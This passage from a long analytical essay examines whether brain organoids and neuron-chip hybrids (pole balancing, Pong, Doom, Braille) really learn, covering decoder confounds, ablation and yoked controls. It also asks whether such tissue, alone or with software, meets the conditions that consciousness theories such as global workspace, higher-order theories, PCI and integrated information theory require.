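Because the decoder was fixed and the training pulses came only between attempts, the improvement almost certainly involved a change in the tissue. After 45 minutes of rest, however, performance fell back to where it had started. Robbins told UC Santa Cruz that the team had shown short-term learning, in which training reliably moves an organoid from its current state to one the researchers have chosen. This description is more careful than saying the organoid learned to balance a pole.

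The software learned too. The organoid lost its gains whenever it rested, but the algorithm tracked the value of different stimulation patterns over an entire experiment. Much of the lasting information about how to get the pole balanced was therefore stored in the software.

In DishBrain, by contrast, every miss was followed by the same kind of random stimulation, and no program worked out which pulses helped. If its results hold up, they are better evidence that neurons can improve by themselves, while the pole experiment is better evidence that outside training can produce a useful change. Keith Hengen, a biologist who did not take part in the pole study, emphasised that the organoids managed this without dopamine, senses or a body, and concluded that the capacity for adaptive computation is "intrinsic to cortical tissue itself". The organoids do show that cortical tissue can be adjusted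 without the brain's usual reward system, but an algorithm did part of that system's job. David Haussler, one of the study's senior researchers, expects that long-term learning will probably need more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several brain regions.

### When only the readout needs training

Some experiments don't need the tissue to change at all. In reservoir computing, researchers send a signal into a complicated physical system, record the response and train a simple program to interpret it. The physical system only has to respond differently to different signals and keep a brief trace of recent ones, and researchers have used ripples in a bucket of water for this.

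In 2023, Cai and colleagues used a brain organoid as the reservoir. According to Robbins and colleagues, the system predicted the behaviour of dynamical equations and classified snippets of speech. The trained readout ran on an ordinary computer. The organoid's connections also changed with stimulation, which some researchers describe as unsupervised learning, meaning that the tissue adapts to its input without feedback on which answers are right. That may be real learning, but a correct classification isn't evidence of it, because a good readout could get the same answer from an organoid that never changed.

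In *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, researchers converted signals from an artificial touch sensor into electrical pulses and classified Braille letters from the organoids' responses. The loop was open, so the organoids' responses did not affect what they received next. The researchers describe the work as a study of encoding and decoding "rather than as a direct test of organoid learning", and leave learning to future closed-loop experiments.

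The same issue arises in Schottlender and colleagues' closed-loop experiment with handwritten digits. They trained the classifier before closing the loop, so the system could tell a 0 from a 1 before the neurons had learned anything from feedback. Only improvement after the classifier stopped training could count as learning by the culture.

### Doom and the decoder that takes over

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of a CL1 playing Doom. The company's Alon Loeffler said the neurons played "a lot like a beginner" and often died, but that the team had solved the problem of connecting them to the game. Doom is much more complicated than Pong, and so is the software. One program converts the game's images and distances into stimulation, and a second converts the neurons' spike counts into actions such as turning or shooting. PPO, one of the algorithms from the Pong comparison,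 drives the training on ordinary computers.

Sean Cole, the independent researcher who wrote the code, published it with a warning that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head" (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so there was a risk that the decoder would learn to play the game without relying on the neurons. According to another note in the code, the CL1 "performs NO computation" and only passes on stimulation and spike counts. This describes the machine's electronics, since the neurons may well transform the signals they receive, but it makes clear that the trainable programs are elsewhere.

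Cole's code also includes a way to test for the problem by ablation, which means removing part of a system to see whether it matters. A user can leave the neural signal intact, replace it with random numbers or set it to zero. If the system plays equally well in all three modes, the neurons aren't contributing to its play.

*We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (Buntz, 2026) reports a version of the experiment without any neurons. Of the 601 runs, 451 used a powerful graphics processor and 150 used a laptop. Scores started from a floor of −1,000, and Buntz counted anything above −600 as a breakthrough. On the graphics processor, 27% of runs with the intact signal reached that level, compared with 7% for random numbers and 8% for zeros. The best scores were −100, −330 and −380 respectively. Results depended heavily on the random starting conditions. The player learned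 only to survive longer and never killed an enemy in any mode.

Buntz concludes that the decoder is not simply playing the game by itself, because it does worse without a structured signal. That is a fair conclusion about the software in those runs, but it is not evidence that living neurons learn, because no neurons were connected and even the "intact" signal came from software. If anything, the runs show that the system can improve without living neurons.

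Running the same ablation test on a living culture wouldn't show whether the neurons had learned anything. If replacing the neural signal with noise made the score collapse, that would show that the decoder was using information from the neurons. But a wire carrying the encoder's signal to the decoder could pass the same test, because cutting it would ruin the game, and nobody would say that the wire had learned to play Doom. The neurons may do more than a wire does, but ablation can't show this because it tests whether a part is needed, not whether it has changed.

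The Doom demonstration is the weakest evidence of learning by neurons among these systems, although it is the most impressive to watch. The programs that stimulate the culture and read its activity can both be trained, and that training might be enough to improve play as long as the culture responds reliably.

### Robots and grids

The robot experiment in *Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators* is a better example of control than of learning, because an organoid can help steer the robot around obstacles without changing, provided it responds to the fixed pattern of light pulses the same way every time. The organoid doesn't have to recognise the obstacle, because the sensor and the programmed light pattern already do that.

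The navigation task from Cortical Labs and Honda Research Institute Europe is closer to DishBrain. Its encoder and decoder are fixed, so we can learn much more about the neurons from it than from the Doom code. But Zhou and colleagues compared different pulse rates and layouts between trials, and when people search for the best settings, they do some of the optimisation. A strict test would fix the best settings in advance and repeat the experiment with fresh cultures.

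A fixed decoder also can't show why the tissue changed. A general rise in firing, or a shift in activity from one side of the chip to the other, could happen to improve the score for a while even if the culture was not responding to the consequences of its moves.

### The control that would settle it

Stimulation alone can greatly change how neural tissue responds. Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, gave two human organoids ten pulses a day on five days over a week. A third organoid of the same age received its first pulses on day 7 and responded across about 93% of the electrode array, while the other two responded across only about 10% that day. The organoids had no task, and their activity did not affect the pulses. The study included only three organoids, but it shows how easily a researcher could mistake the effects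 of repeated stimulation for learning or ageing.

Even a rising score in a closed loop may not reflect anything specific to neurons. Robbins and colleagues mention an experiment in which a hydrogel, a water-rich material with no cells in it, improved at Pong when researchers connected it to the game. Some materials keep a trace of the currents that have passed through them, which can be enough to raise the score in a simple game.

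The best control for both problems is a *yoked* culture, which works like the second group in the glucose test. Researchers would take two cultures from the same batch, with the same age and history of stimulation. One would play the game, and the other would receive an exact copy of the first culture's stimulation, including the feedback after hits and misses. Both would get identical input, but only the first culture's firing would affect the game and the stimulation that followed.

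Afterwards, both cultures would play the game with the same fixed encoder and decoder and with no training pulses. If the yoked culture played just as well, stimulation alone would explain the improvement. If the first culture played better across many pairs, the link between its actions and the stimulation that followed must have mattered. Testing again after an hour and after a day would show whether the change lasted.

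Researchers could then reverse the controls, so that activity which used to move the paddle up moved it down. A culture that was learning from the consequences of its activity should get worse and then recover, while its yoked partner should not recover to the same extent. If the learning depends on lasting changes at synapses, a drug that blocks those changes should prevent the recovery.

For systems with a trainable decoder, such as the one in the Doom demonstration, researchers would first have to freeze both the program that stimulates the culture and the one that decodes its activity. Otherwise the decoder could learn the new controls during the test and hide the culture's failure to learn. In the pole experiment, the yoked organoid would also need to receive the training pulses that the algorithm had chosen for its partner. If it improved as much as its partner, the benefit would come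 from the pattern of pulses itself. If it didn't, the pulses must have worked because the algorithm had fitted them to the partner's activity.

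## Whether the tissue has the recurrence, broadcasting and self-monitoring that theories require

Cultures that always outperformed their yoked controls would show only that their firing had adapted to its consequences. Recurrent processing theory, global workspace theory and higher-order theories are about how activity is organised inside a system. A culture could learn Pong without the organisation these theories require, and might have that organisation even if it never learned anything. Electrodes can detect some of the relevant activity, and several groups have recorded organoids in enough detail to compare them with the theories' requirements.

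### Loops among neurons and loops among stages

Any living network of cortical neurons contains loops. Sharf and colleagues (2022), in *Functional neuronal circuitry and oscillatory dynamics in human brain organoids*, used the timing of spikes to infer which neurons in an organoid were functionally connected. They found many weak connections around a skeleton of far fewer strong ones. Groups of neurons also fired together strongly enough to produce slow voltage waves, and individual spikes tended to occur at particular points in these waves.

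Practically every cortical organoid has loops of this kind, but Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires feedback between stages of perception. To satisfy it, tissue would need an input with some structure and at least two stages that process it differently, and the later stage would have to alter the earlier stage's response. Kosik (2024), in *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet*, warns that if the firing merely mirrors the stimulation, crediting the tissue with perception is like saying that a camera has vision.

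Linked organoids come a little closer to the recurrence that theories require. Osaki and colleagues (2024), in *Complex activity and short-term plasticity of human cerebral organoids reciprocally connected with axons*, put two organoids at opposite ends of a narrow channel, and each grew fibres along it to the other. When one organoid fired a burst, the other followed after a slight delay. Blocking the fibres greatly reduced the bursting, so the loop was helping to sustain it. But both organoids were the same kind of tissue and neither was processing anything, so there was no reason to call one the earlier stage and the other the later.

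An assembloid of thalamus and cortex has two ordered stages, because in a brain the thalamus relays signals from the senses to the cortex. SciTechDaily describes one in which fibres grew in both directions and formed synapses, and the cortical part matured further than cortical tissue grown alone. Scientific Frontline (2025) adds that activity spread in a wave from the thalamic part to the cortical part. The assembloid still lacks sensory input, and the reports don't specify whether the returning fibres change how the thalamic part responds. Lamme is also mainly interested in feedback between areas of the cortex, and this assembloid has only one cortical area.

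Recurrent processing theory requires perceptual stages and a larger loop in the same tissue. Pașca's group has built both, but in separate assembloids. The stages are in an assembloid of the pain pathway. The Transmitter's *Assembloids illuminate circuit-level changes linked to autism, neurodevelopment* describes the loop, a second four-part assembloid that joins cortex, striatum, midbrain and thalamus.

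If someone combined them, they could test for feedback by silencing the returning fibres while a stimulus arrives. The first part of the early stage's response should stay the same, because it comes before any feedback, but the later part should change. Recording without silencing anything would be harder to interpret. In a brain, signals travelling up from the senses mostly use fast gamma rhythms, while those travelling back down mostly use slower alpha and beta rhythms. Kosik thinks this two-way traffic would be very difficult to detect in an organoid, partly because the cortical layers that may handle it are poorly defined there.

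Existing tissue does not satisfy recurrent processing theory. But it lacks something fairly specific, which researchers might be able to supply by combining assembloids they already know how to grow.

### Theories that ask for less

Global workspace theory is global because it holds that a content becomes conscious only when it reaches much of the system. On a local theory, activity in one small, specialised region can be enough. Lamme's theory leans toward the local side, since feedback within the visual system may be all it takes, and the neurobiologist Semir Zeki holds a still more local view.

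The brain handles colour and motion in different areas. Damage to one area can leave a person unable to see motion but still able to see colour, and damage to the other can do the reverse. People also perceive a change in colour slightly before a simultaneous change in direction of motion. From this evidence, Zeki concludes that each area produces its own "microconsciousness" of a single attribute, and that the unified experience of a scene comes later.

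Sceptics about organoids often assume a global theory of consciousness. If Zeki is right, a small network might support a very simple experience even without a workspace.

The tissue would still need the right kind of network. An area of cortex handles colour because of what it extracts from its input. For example, it compares light from different parts of a scene, which is why a red apple looks red both in daylight and under a lamp. The closest thing to this in a dish is an organoid with optic vesicles, the structures from which eyes develop. Lavazza reports that light of various intensities can trigger activity in these organoids, and suggests testing them with different wavelengths and comparing the results with infants' responses to colours. A difference between wavelengths would be weak evidence, because light-sensitive cells absorb some wavelengths better than others even if nothing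 processes colour. Stronger evidence would be neurons that kept responding to the same surface colour as the lighting changed, or to one direction of motion regardless of brightness.

The evidence for local theories also has a gap. Zeki's evidence comes from people who are awake and whose brains are otherwise mostly intact. Losing the colour area removes colour from their experience but leaves the rest. That doesn't show that the area would have any experience on its own, and the fusiform face area leaves the same question open. An organoid could more easily have the structure that local theories require, but these theories don't offer a better way to find out whether it is conscious.

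### What a broadcast would have to carry

*Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (Owen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) sets out what global workspace theory would require of an organoid. It would need specialised systems, a workspace that can receive content from any of them, and connections that carry that content to all the others. In an adult brain, the workspace is a network of long-range neurons, mostly in the frontal and parietal cortex. Owen and colleagues don't require that anatomy, because the theory concerns the roles the parts play, and other structures in an organoid could play them.

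Lavazza (2020), in *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness*, thinks size alone makes broadcasting extremely unlikely. A human brain broadcasts over connections that are centimetres long, and an organoid is only millimetres wide. But short fibres might be enough in a small piece of tissue. A mouse's brain is less than two centimetres long, and it would be odd to rule out a workspace in mice for that reason. The more serious problem is that an organoid may have no specialised systems for the fibres to connect.

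It is also hard to tell whether an organoid has any specialised systems. Scientists know that Broca's area is involved in speech because it becomes active when people speak. An organoid doesn't speak, see or remember in any way that researchers could match with activity in one of its parts. Owen and colleagues add that even an exact copy of Broca's area might not have the same function without a mouth to control. They also ask workspace theorists to say how many specialised systems a broadcast has to reach, and whether one or two would be enough. Without an answer, nobody can say whether a pair of linked organoids is too small to count as a workspace.

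Wood and colleagues treat synchronised activity in organoids as the beginnings of a broadcast, and they find its spontaneity especially significant. Their case depends on what kind of synchrony it is.

The best-known recordings are in *Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids model early human brain network development* (Trujillo, Gao and colleagues, 2019). Over ten months, the cortical organoids became steadily more active, and their firing, bursting and synchrony increased more than in flat cultures. They developed regular rhythms of up to two or three waves per second, with faster rhythms nested inside them. The rhythms depended on glutamate and GABA, the main chemicals that neurons use to excite and inhibit one another. The activity later became less regular.

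The team then trained a program to estimate the age of premature babies from their brain waves, using recordings made between 24 and 38 weeks after conception. When they gave it recordings from organoids, it could estimate the organoids' ages too. Lavazza's 2020 article says the software found no significant differences between the babies and the organoids, which overstates the result. A program can estimate age from a few features that change steadily, such as the length of the quiet gaps between bursts, and two recordings could share those features but differ in nearly everything else.

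The pattern the organoids share with premature babies is also simple. In *Spontaneous activation of cortical somatosensory networks depresses their excitability in preterm human neonates*, Whitehead, Laudiano-Dray and colleagues (2026) describe the babies' cortical activity as large bursts separated by periods of relative quiet, and report that a burst leaves the network less excitable. Producing bursts and pauses doesn't require a workspace, and it is uncertain what premature babies experience in any case.

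Nadimi and colleagues tried to measure more directly how a signal spreads. They placed organoids on a chip with 4,096 electrodes, stimulated each one along a line of 26 to 29 electrodes, and planned to follow the activity from neuron to neuron. Near and distant tissue peaked at practically the same time, within tens of milliseconds of the start of the burst, although the team had expected tissue near the line to respond first. Because they could not detect the signal spreading, they had to drop their planned measures of how far it travelled.

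A burst like this is global in that it reaches almost the whole organoid, but it carries content only if different inputs produce different bursts. Nadimi and colleagues couldn't check this because they gave each organoid only one pattern of stimulation.

The experiment also raises doubts about whether the tissue could sustain a workspace, which has to carry one content after another, often several in a minute. The pulses came 30 seconds apart. In one organoid, the first pulse of the day set off about 50,000 spikes on day 1 and still about 37,000 on day 7, but the average over all of the day's pulses fell from about 32,000 to 8,500. By day 7, the organoid could no longer sustain its strong initial response. The study used only one type of stimulation, so it doesn't show whether gentler or more varied input would have the same effect.

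Duenki and Ikeuchi (2026), in *Multi-organoid loop cerebral connectoids exhibit enhanced neuronal network dynamics and sequence-specific entrainment*, joined three or four organoids in a ring and compared the rings with pairs and single organoids. Larger networks tended to stay active for longer, fire more bursts and show richer patterns of timing. They also came closer to a critical state, in which activity neither dies out quickly nor spreads through the whole network at once. Brains seem to operate near this state, which may help them process information efficiently.

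*Connecting Brain Organoids to Build Dynamic Neural Networks* reports that each organoid kept its own rhythm while responding to its neighbours, and that bursts moved through the ring in waves. The researchers also used light to stimulate the organoids in a fixed order for 12 hours. Afterwards, spontaneous activity followed that order more often. The network had retained some information about its past input, which a uniform burst cannot do.

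This still falls short of a workspace. All the organoids were of the same general type, so they provided no specialised processes to receive a broadcast. The University of Tokyo's *What are neural organoids?* says the method can link as many as 18, but adding more of the same type wouldn't provide those processes. The experiment also didn't test for competition.

A test for competition would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could find two patterns of stimulation that each spread through the whole network when delivered alone, then deliver both at once to different organoids. If the network has a workspace, only one pattern should spread, and the other organoids' responses should show which one. A weak stimulus should also stay local as researchers strengthen it, until it passes some threshold and suddenly spreads through the whole network, which workspace theorists call ignition. The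 three-organoid experiment from the same laboratory met part of this standard, because activity in the third organoid indicated which site the researchers had stimulated.

Scientific Frontline reports that in the cortical part of the thalamus-cortex assembloid, the two types of excitatory neuron that send fibres to the thalamus fired in synchrony, but a third type, called intratelencephalic neurons, did not. In a brain, intratelencephalic neurons carry signals between areas of the cortex, so a cortical workspace would depend heavily on them. Their lack of synchrony may therefore be an obstacle to broadcasting. But in the assembloid they had no second cortical area to connect to, and they might behave differently if they did.

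Workspace theorists also look for a brain wave called the P3b, which appears about a third of a second after a stimulus, mainly when a person reports having noticed it. Owen and colleagues ask whether a similar wave would mean the same thing in an organoid. It probably wouldn't mean much without other evidence. Activity lasts longer in linked organoids because it circulates, so we would expect some of it to arrive late even if the network had not selected or broadcast anything.

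### Keeping track of its own states

There is the least evidence that the tissue has what higher-order theories require. According to Kosik, these theories depend on large areas of the cortex working together to form "meta-representations", meaning representations of the system's own representations. Many versions emphasise the prefrontal cortex. Wood and colleagues cite some markers of prefrontal tissue, but markers only identify the type of cell and don't show whether the cells monitor anything.

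It is unclear what self-monitoring would look like in a recording. Suppose one region of an assembloid responds to light and a second region responds to the first. The second region's firing depends on the first region's state, but it may only be passing on information about the light. To represent the first region's state, the second would have to track something about the response itself, such as its reliability.

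People do this when they judge how confident they are. Someone shown the same faint light twice may be sure they saw it the first time and unsure the second. Researchers could look for a simple equivalent by presenting two similar stimuli many times and checking whether activity in the second region predicted how well the first region told them apart each time. They would also need to show that the tissue used this information, perhaps by waiting for more input when the first region had distinguished the stimuli poorly. The recordings described above included no test like this.

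Even if one region of the tissue tracked the reliability of its neighbour, the tissue might not satisfy Rosenthal's theory, which requires a system to represent *itself* as being in a state. The region could track its neighbour without representing a self to which both belong. Kosik suspects that a system gets the distinction between inside and outside from having a body, and an organoid has no body.

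The temporal circuit hypothesis, which Owen and colleagues also apply to organoids, makes the self just as important but ties it to particular brain networks. According to the hypothesis, consciousness depends on moving back and forth between two networks. The default mode network is most active when people think about themselves or let their minds wander, and the dorsal attention network is most active when they attend to their surroundings. A driver on a familiar route may be daydreaming until another car cuts in, and then the balance of activity shifts abruptly towards the dorsal attention network. The anterior insula, a brain region, helps control the shift. In people who are anaesthetised or unconscious after a brain injury, activity reaches both networks less often.

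An organoid would need one system that represents itself, another that represents its environment, and something that shifts the balance between the two. Owen and colleagues allow that these systems could be quite different from the networks in an adult brain. Existing organoids alternate between bursts and quiet, but neither phase represents the organoid or its surroundings.

Owen and colleagues also argue that scientists studying these networks in people can assume there is a self whose experiences the networks support, because people can usually describe their experiences, but that nobody can assume this about an organoid. Trees and kidney organoids are alive and well organised but presumably have no self, and recording from a brain organoid doesn't reveal whether it has one.

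A hybrid has better prospects here than an isolated organoid. Its encoder gives it signals about an environment, and if the culture's moves affected its glucose supply, it would also have an internal condition to track. It would still need to represent both the environment and that condition, and to shift between them.

### Measuring complexity with a pulse

It would be useful to have a measure of consciousness that did not require finding a workspace or a monitor first. The leading candidate is the *perturbational complexity index*. Its inventors drew on integrated information theory, but doctors can use it without accepting that theory. In people, the procedure has four main steps:

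1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse into one patch of cortex, and the researchers repeat this many times.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record how the rest of the cortex responds.
3. Software turns the response into a grid, with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment. It enters 1 where activity rises significantly above the background and 0 elsewhere.
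4. The software compresses the grid, much as a computer compresses a file, to see how much of it is repetition.

The score is then:

*PCI* = *c* × log₂ *L* / (*L* × *H*)

Here *c* is the number of distinct patterns the compression algorithm finds, *L* is the number of cells in the grid, and *H* is the entropy of the 1s and 0s, calculated with the same formula Kagan and colleagues used for spikes in DishBrain. Dividing by *L* × *H* and multiplying by log₂ *L* corrects for the size of the grid and the proportion of 1s. A large, completely random grid would score about 1.

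A response gets a low score if the pulse affects only nearby tissue, because most rows of the grid stay empty and the grid compresses well. It also gets a low score if the whole cortex responds in the same way, since a repetitive grid compresses well too. A high score requires activity that reaches many places and differs between them.

Researchers first checked the index in people who could say whether they had been conscious. Lavazza explains that scores were always higher when people were conscious than when they were in non-REM sleep, or under anaesthesia with midazolam, xenon or propofol, and reported no experience after waking. Researchers then applied the index to patients with brain injuries who couldn't respond, and the results fitted evidence from the patients' behaviour.

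The coil is much too large to stimulate one part of an organoid without affecting the rest. Kosik reported in 2024 that nobody had the data to calculate the index for organoids, and suggested using a grid of electrodes to stimulate the tissue and record its response. Researchers have already tested versions of this approach on simpler preparations, including slices of cortex and, in a 2021 study by Colombi and colleagues, flat cultures.

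Colombi and colleagues treated the cultures with carbachol, a drug that mimics a chemical that helps keep the brain awake. In cortical slices, drugs of this kind reduce sleep-like slow waves and make responses to a pulse more complex. In the cultures, spontaneous activity became much more complex, but the index rose only moderately. The team suggested that chemistry isn't enough and that a network may also need the right architecture, which flat cultures lack. The result also shows that spontaneous activity can look much richer without a matching change in how the neurons affect one another.

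Nadimi and colleagues did not calculate the index, but a burst that engages nearly the whole array at once is a large, uniform response, which should score low. The rings of linked organoids might score higher, because each organoid keeps some of its own rhythm. Someone should measure both with the same equipment.

Using the same equipment matters because scores depend on the recording method. A scalp electrode combines signals from a very large number of neurons, while an electrode on a chip can pick up individual spikes. The same tissue could score differently on a chip with 60 electrodes than on one with 4,096, or after a weak pulse than after a strong one. A threshold that separates conscious from unconscious people therefore can't simply be applied to tissue in a dish.

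Lavazza proposes extending the scale gradually. Researchers would start with adults who are awake, asleep, dreaming, anaesthetised or brain-injured, then move on to newborns, other primates, rodents and finally organoids. This might produce a common scale for complexity, but researchers would have no reports or behaviour to check the organoids' scores against.

A deeper limit is that no organoid is known to have been conscious, so there is no conscious baseline for comparison. The human results compare conscious brains with similar brains, or the same brains, when unconscious. They show that complexity falls when consciousness is lost in a brain that already has everything else consciousness requires. A high score would be a good reason to study an organoid more carefully and treat it more cautiously, but it would not show that the organoid had a workspace, a monitor or any experience. A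 low score would be more reassuring, though less so to someone who accepts a local theory like Zeki's, on which a small network could be conscious without involving the rest of the tissue.

### Adding a workspace or a monitor in software

Engineers could build these functions into a system rather than wait for tissue to develop them. They could place several cultures on separate chips and give each a different kind of input, perhaps smell for one and touch for another. A program would compare the cultures' activity, select the strongest signal, and stimulate all of them with a pattern representing it. The system would then have specialised processes, competition and a broadcast. Someone could already try this on the linked machines that HIVE provides.

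A second program, the monitor, could measure how consistently a culture responds to its input and send back one pattern of pulses for "reliable" and another for "unreliable".

Whether such a workspace counts depends partly on why someone accepts the theory. Owen and colleagues note that under global workspace theory even a computer could be conscious if it had mechanisms for global broadcast. A theorist who agrees could accept the design, but the living tissue would add nothing. A biological naturalist would object that the selection happens outside the tissue.

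Engineers could reduce this conflict by having the software only carry signals between cultures, leaving the cultures to compete by inhibiting one another, rather than having it choose a winner. The electronics would then serve roughly the same purpose as long nerve fibres. Replacing a length of nerve fibre with a wire probably wouldn't make a person unconscious, so a wire between two cultures may not prevent consciousness either. But no one has grown cultures that compete in this way, and electrodes carry far less information than a bundle of fibres does.

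The monitor is harder to move from the program into the tissue. A doctor who reads a patient's brain waves represents the patient's state, but this doesn't make the patient represent it. Likewise, a program that reads a culture's activity may represent the culture's state without the culture doing so. Sending the reading back as pulses doesn't obviously change that, because the culture would have to use them as a sign of its own state, and it might respond to them as it does to any other stimulation. If the program and the culture belong to one system, however, that system does contain a representation of its own state.

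Owen and colleagues run into a similar problem with human organoids implanted in animals' brains. A broadcast in the animal's brain might have to reach the organoid to count as global, but only if the organoid is part of that brain. They find nothing in workspace theory that settles what would make it part of the brain. The same uncertainty applies to a culture wired to a program. Until someone can say where one system ends and another begins, it will be unclear whether the software gives the hybrid a workspace and a monitor or merely runs beside the tissue.

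## Integrated information, and whether tissue and chip form one system

If living tissue meets one theory's condition and the software beside it meets another's, no single thing has met both. A room with a pigeon and a chess computer contains something that can fly and something that can play chess, but nothing that can do both. A hybrid could therefore satisfy every theory only if it had one *bearer*, a single thing that meets all the conditions.

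An optimist can reply that a whole often owes its abilities to different parts, as a person sees with eyes and digests with a stomach. We need a similar reply for human beings, because the theories focus on different parts of them. Workspace theorists look mostly to the frontal and parietal cortex, defenders of IIT look mostly to the back of the cortex, and some embodied theorists want to include the rest of the body. If no single part of a person has to satisfy every theory, it would be unfair to demand that a single part of a hybrid do so.

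But the reply works only if tissue and chip belong together as a person's organs do, and not just as the pigeon and the computer do. Most theories of consciousness don't specify where one system ends and another begins, but IIT does. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that IIT provides a rule for dividing the world into pieces as well as a measure to apply to them.

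### How IIT draws the boundary

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from cause-effect power. A group of units, such as neurons, has this power over itself if its present state makes some of its past and future states more likely than they would be by chance. To measure it, a researcher would have to put the units into every possible state and record which state followed. The results form a table of probabilities, and the rest of the calculation uses only that table, with no separate information about what the units are made of.

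The researcher then checks whether the group acts as a whole, by dividing it into parts and replacing the signals between them with random noise. Let *p* be the probability that the intact group gives to the future state it favours most, and *p*cut the probability of that state after the cut. The loss is:

*φ* = *p* × log₂(*p* / *p*cut)

A similar formula covers past states, and the smaller of the two losses counts. The researcher repeats this for every possible cut, then divides each cut's loss by the number of connections it could have broken, so that large and small cuts can be compared fairly. The cut with the lowest result is the least damaging, and the group's score is the loss from that cut before division. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023) reasons that nothing can exist as one system more than it does "across its weakest link".

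Some cuts block signals in only one direction. If one part of a group affects the rest but the rest doesn't affect it, a cut that blocks signals back to that part changes nothing, so the group's integrated information is zero.

Many overlapping groups can score above zero, such as a pair of neurons, the patch around them and the whole culture. Under IIT's exclusion rule, only the highest-scoring of these overlapping groups is conscious, even if another scores almost as high. In one simulated network that Albantakis and colleagues analyse, a trio of units scores 0.13 and a pair inside it scores 0.17, so the pair is a candidate for consciousness and the trio is not.

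This score, small phi (*φ*), determines the system's boundary. A second quantity, capital Phi (Φ), measures how much experience the highest-scoring group has. It is the sum of the causal powers of the group's subsets and the relations among them.

### Two neurons and a chip

A toy example shows what the exclusion rule could mean for a hybrid. Suppose each of two neurons fires if and only if the other fired a moment before. Their next state is certain, so *p* is 1. If one link is cut by replacing its signal with noise, the receiving neuron matches the prediction only half the time, and the loss is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 unit. Cutting both links raises the loss to 2 units. The loss per link is the same for both cuts, and in a tie the larger total counts, so the pair scores 2.

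Now add a chip element that tries to copy one of the neurons and gets it right 60% of the time. It can also stimulate the neurons, since otherwise the trio would score zero, but at the moment it is silent. The trio's most likely next state now has a probability of 1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. Cutting the chip element's input lowers its accuracy from 60% to 50%, so the loss is:

0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.5) ≈ 0.16

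Every cut between the neurons does more damage than this, so the trio can score only about 0.16, or double that if cutting the chip's return link does exactly the same damage. The pair still scores 2, because the calculation holds everything outside the pair fixed. Since the pair scores higher than the trio, it forms the system, and the chip element is only part of its surroundings.

The scores depend on which version of the formula we use. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) changed it in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* so that a perfectly predictable system scores zero, because a system with only one possible future can't make a difference to itself. Real neurons are less predictable. If each neuron copies the other correctly 90% of the time, the pair scores about 0.30 under the new formula. Cutting the chip element's input makes a difference of about 0.13, so the tissue alone still scores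 higher than the tissue and chip together.

The chip element is excluded because its connection is poor, not because it is silicon. Albantakis and colleagues also analyse a ring of six units in which each copies the one before it almost perfectly. The ring scores 1.74, and no smaller group within it is integrated, because leaving out any unit breaks the loop. If five of the units were neurons and the sixth were a chip element that read one neuron and drove the next just as reliably, the formula would give the same result, and the highest-scoring group would include both neurons and silicon.

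A real decoder may well read neurons with better than 60% accuracy. But the example shows that the tissue and chip would form one system only if cutting the connection between them did about as much damage as cutting through the tissue itself.

### The tissue may not be one system either

Even if the chip is excluded, the whole culture may not be the system with the most integrated information. Marshall and colleagues simulated a network of eight connected units, and their method split it into a cluster of five, a pair and a single unit. The single unit, which had a strong connection to itself, had the most integrated information. A culture of 200,000 neurons could likewise contain thousands of tiny systems and no large one.

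Noise and degeneracy make this outcome more likely. In a four-unit network from the same paper, noise that made one unit correct only 60% of the time cut the network's power to specify its own next state from 4 units to 1.95. Degeneracy means that many different states lead to the same result. If almost any activity in an organoid ends in the same organoid-wide burst, the burst carries little information about what came before it. An organoid that fires all together might therefore look highly integrated but score badly.

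To count as one system, fused or linked organoids would also need the fibres between them to be nearly as effective as the connections inside each one. Otherwise the weakest connections would be at the join, and each organoid would count separately.

Something similar may be true of people. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that the winning group in a human brain lies mainly in the back of the cortex, where specialised neurons form dense, overlapping grids. The cerebellum has several times as many neurons as the cortex and connects to it, but its modular layout seems to leave it outside the group. If so, living neurons can be numerous and connected to a conscious system without being part of it.

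### Why computers score badly whatever they run

*Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes IIT's condition for consciousness as neither computational nor distinctively biological. Neither performing the right computation nor being alive is therefore enough to satisfy it.

Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three tiny circuits that could each run a tollbooth by counting eight coins before opening the gate. All three go through equivalent sequences of internal states but are wired differently. The first has a capital Phi of 21.01 and the second 3.64. The third isn't a single system, because one of its units sends signals to the other two and gets none back.

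A conventional computer is an extreme case of the same mismatch between what a system does and how it is wired. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), such a computer would probably break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues argue for a similar conclusion in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024). A program may simulate a network of neurons that all affect one another, but the physical processor updates them a few at a time, reusing the same circuits.

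The philosopher David Chalmers has questioned this verdict. Applying IIT means considering every way of grouping a system's parts and keeping the one with the highest score, so he asks why a computer's parts couldn't be grouped into the units of the program it is running. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the reply that IIT applies to the full physical causal structure, in which even inactive elements count, so implementing a network virtually isn't enough. IIT 4.0 also requires each larger unit to be more integrated than anything inside it. A simulated neuron scattered across a computer's memory would probably fail that test, though nobody has checked this for a real computer.

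If engineers added a workspace or monitor to a hybrid as software on an ordinary processor, it would therefore stay outside the winning group, however well it worked. So would the Doom decoder, even if it learned to play very well.

IIT does not rule out consciousness in silicon. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) notes that the theory allows for consciousness in a neuromorphic computer, whose physical circuits interact as neurons do. *AI and Consciousness* describes IIT as potentially very liberal in attributing consciousness to machines, since engineers could easily design systems with as much integrated information as they liked. A large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher capital Phi than any organoid, even with every gate switched off.

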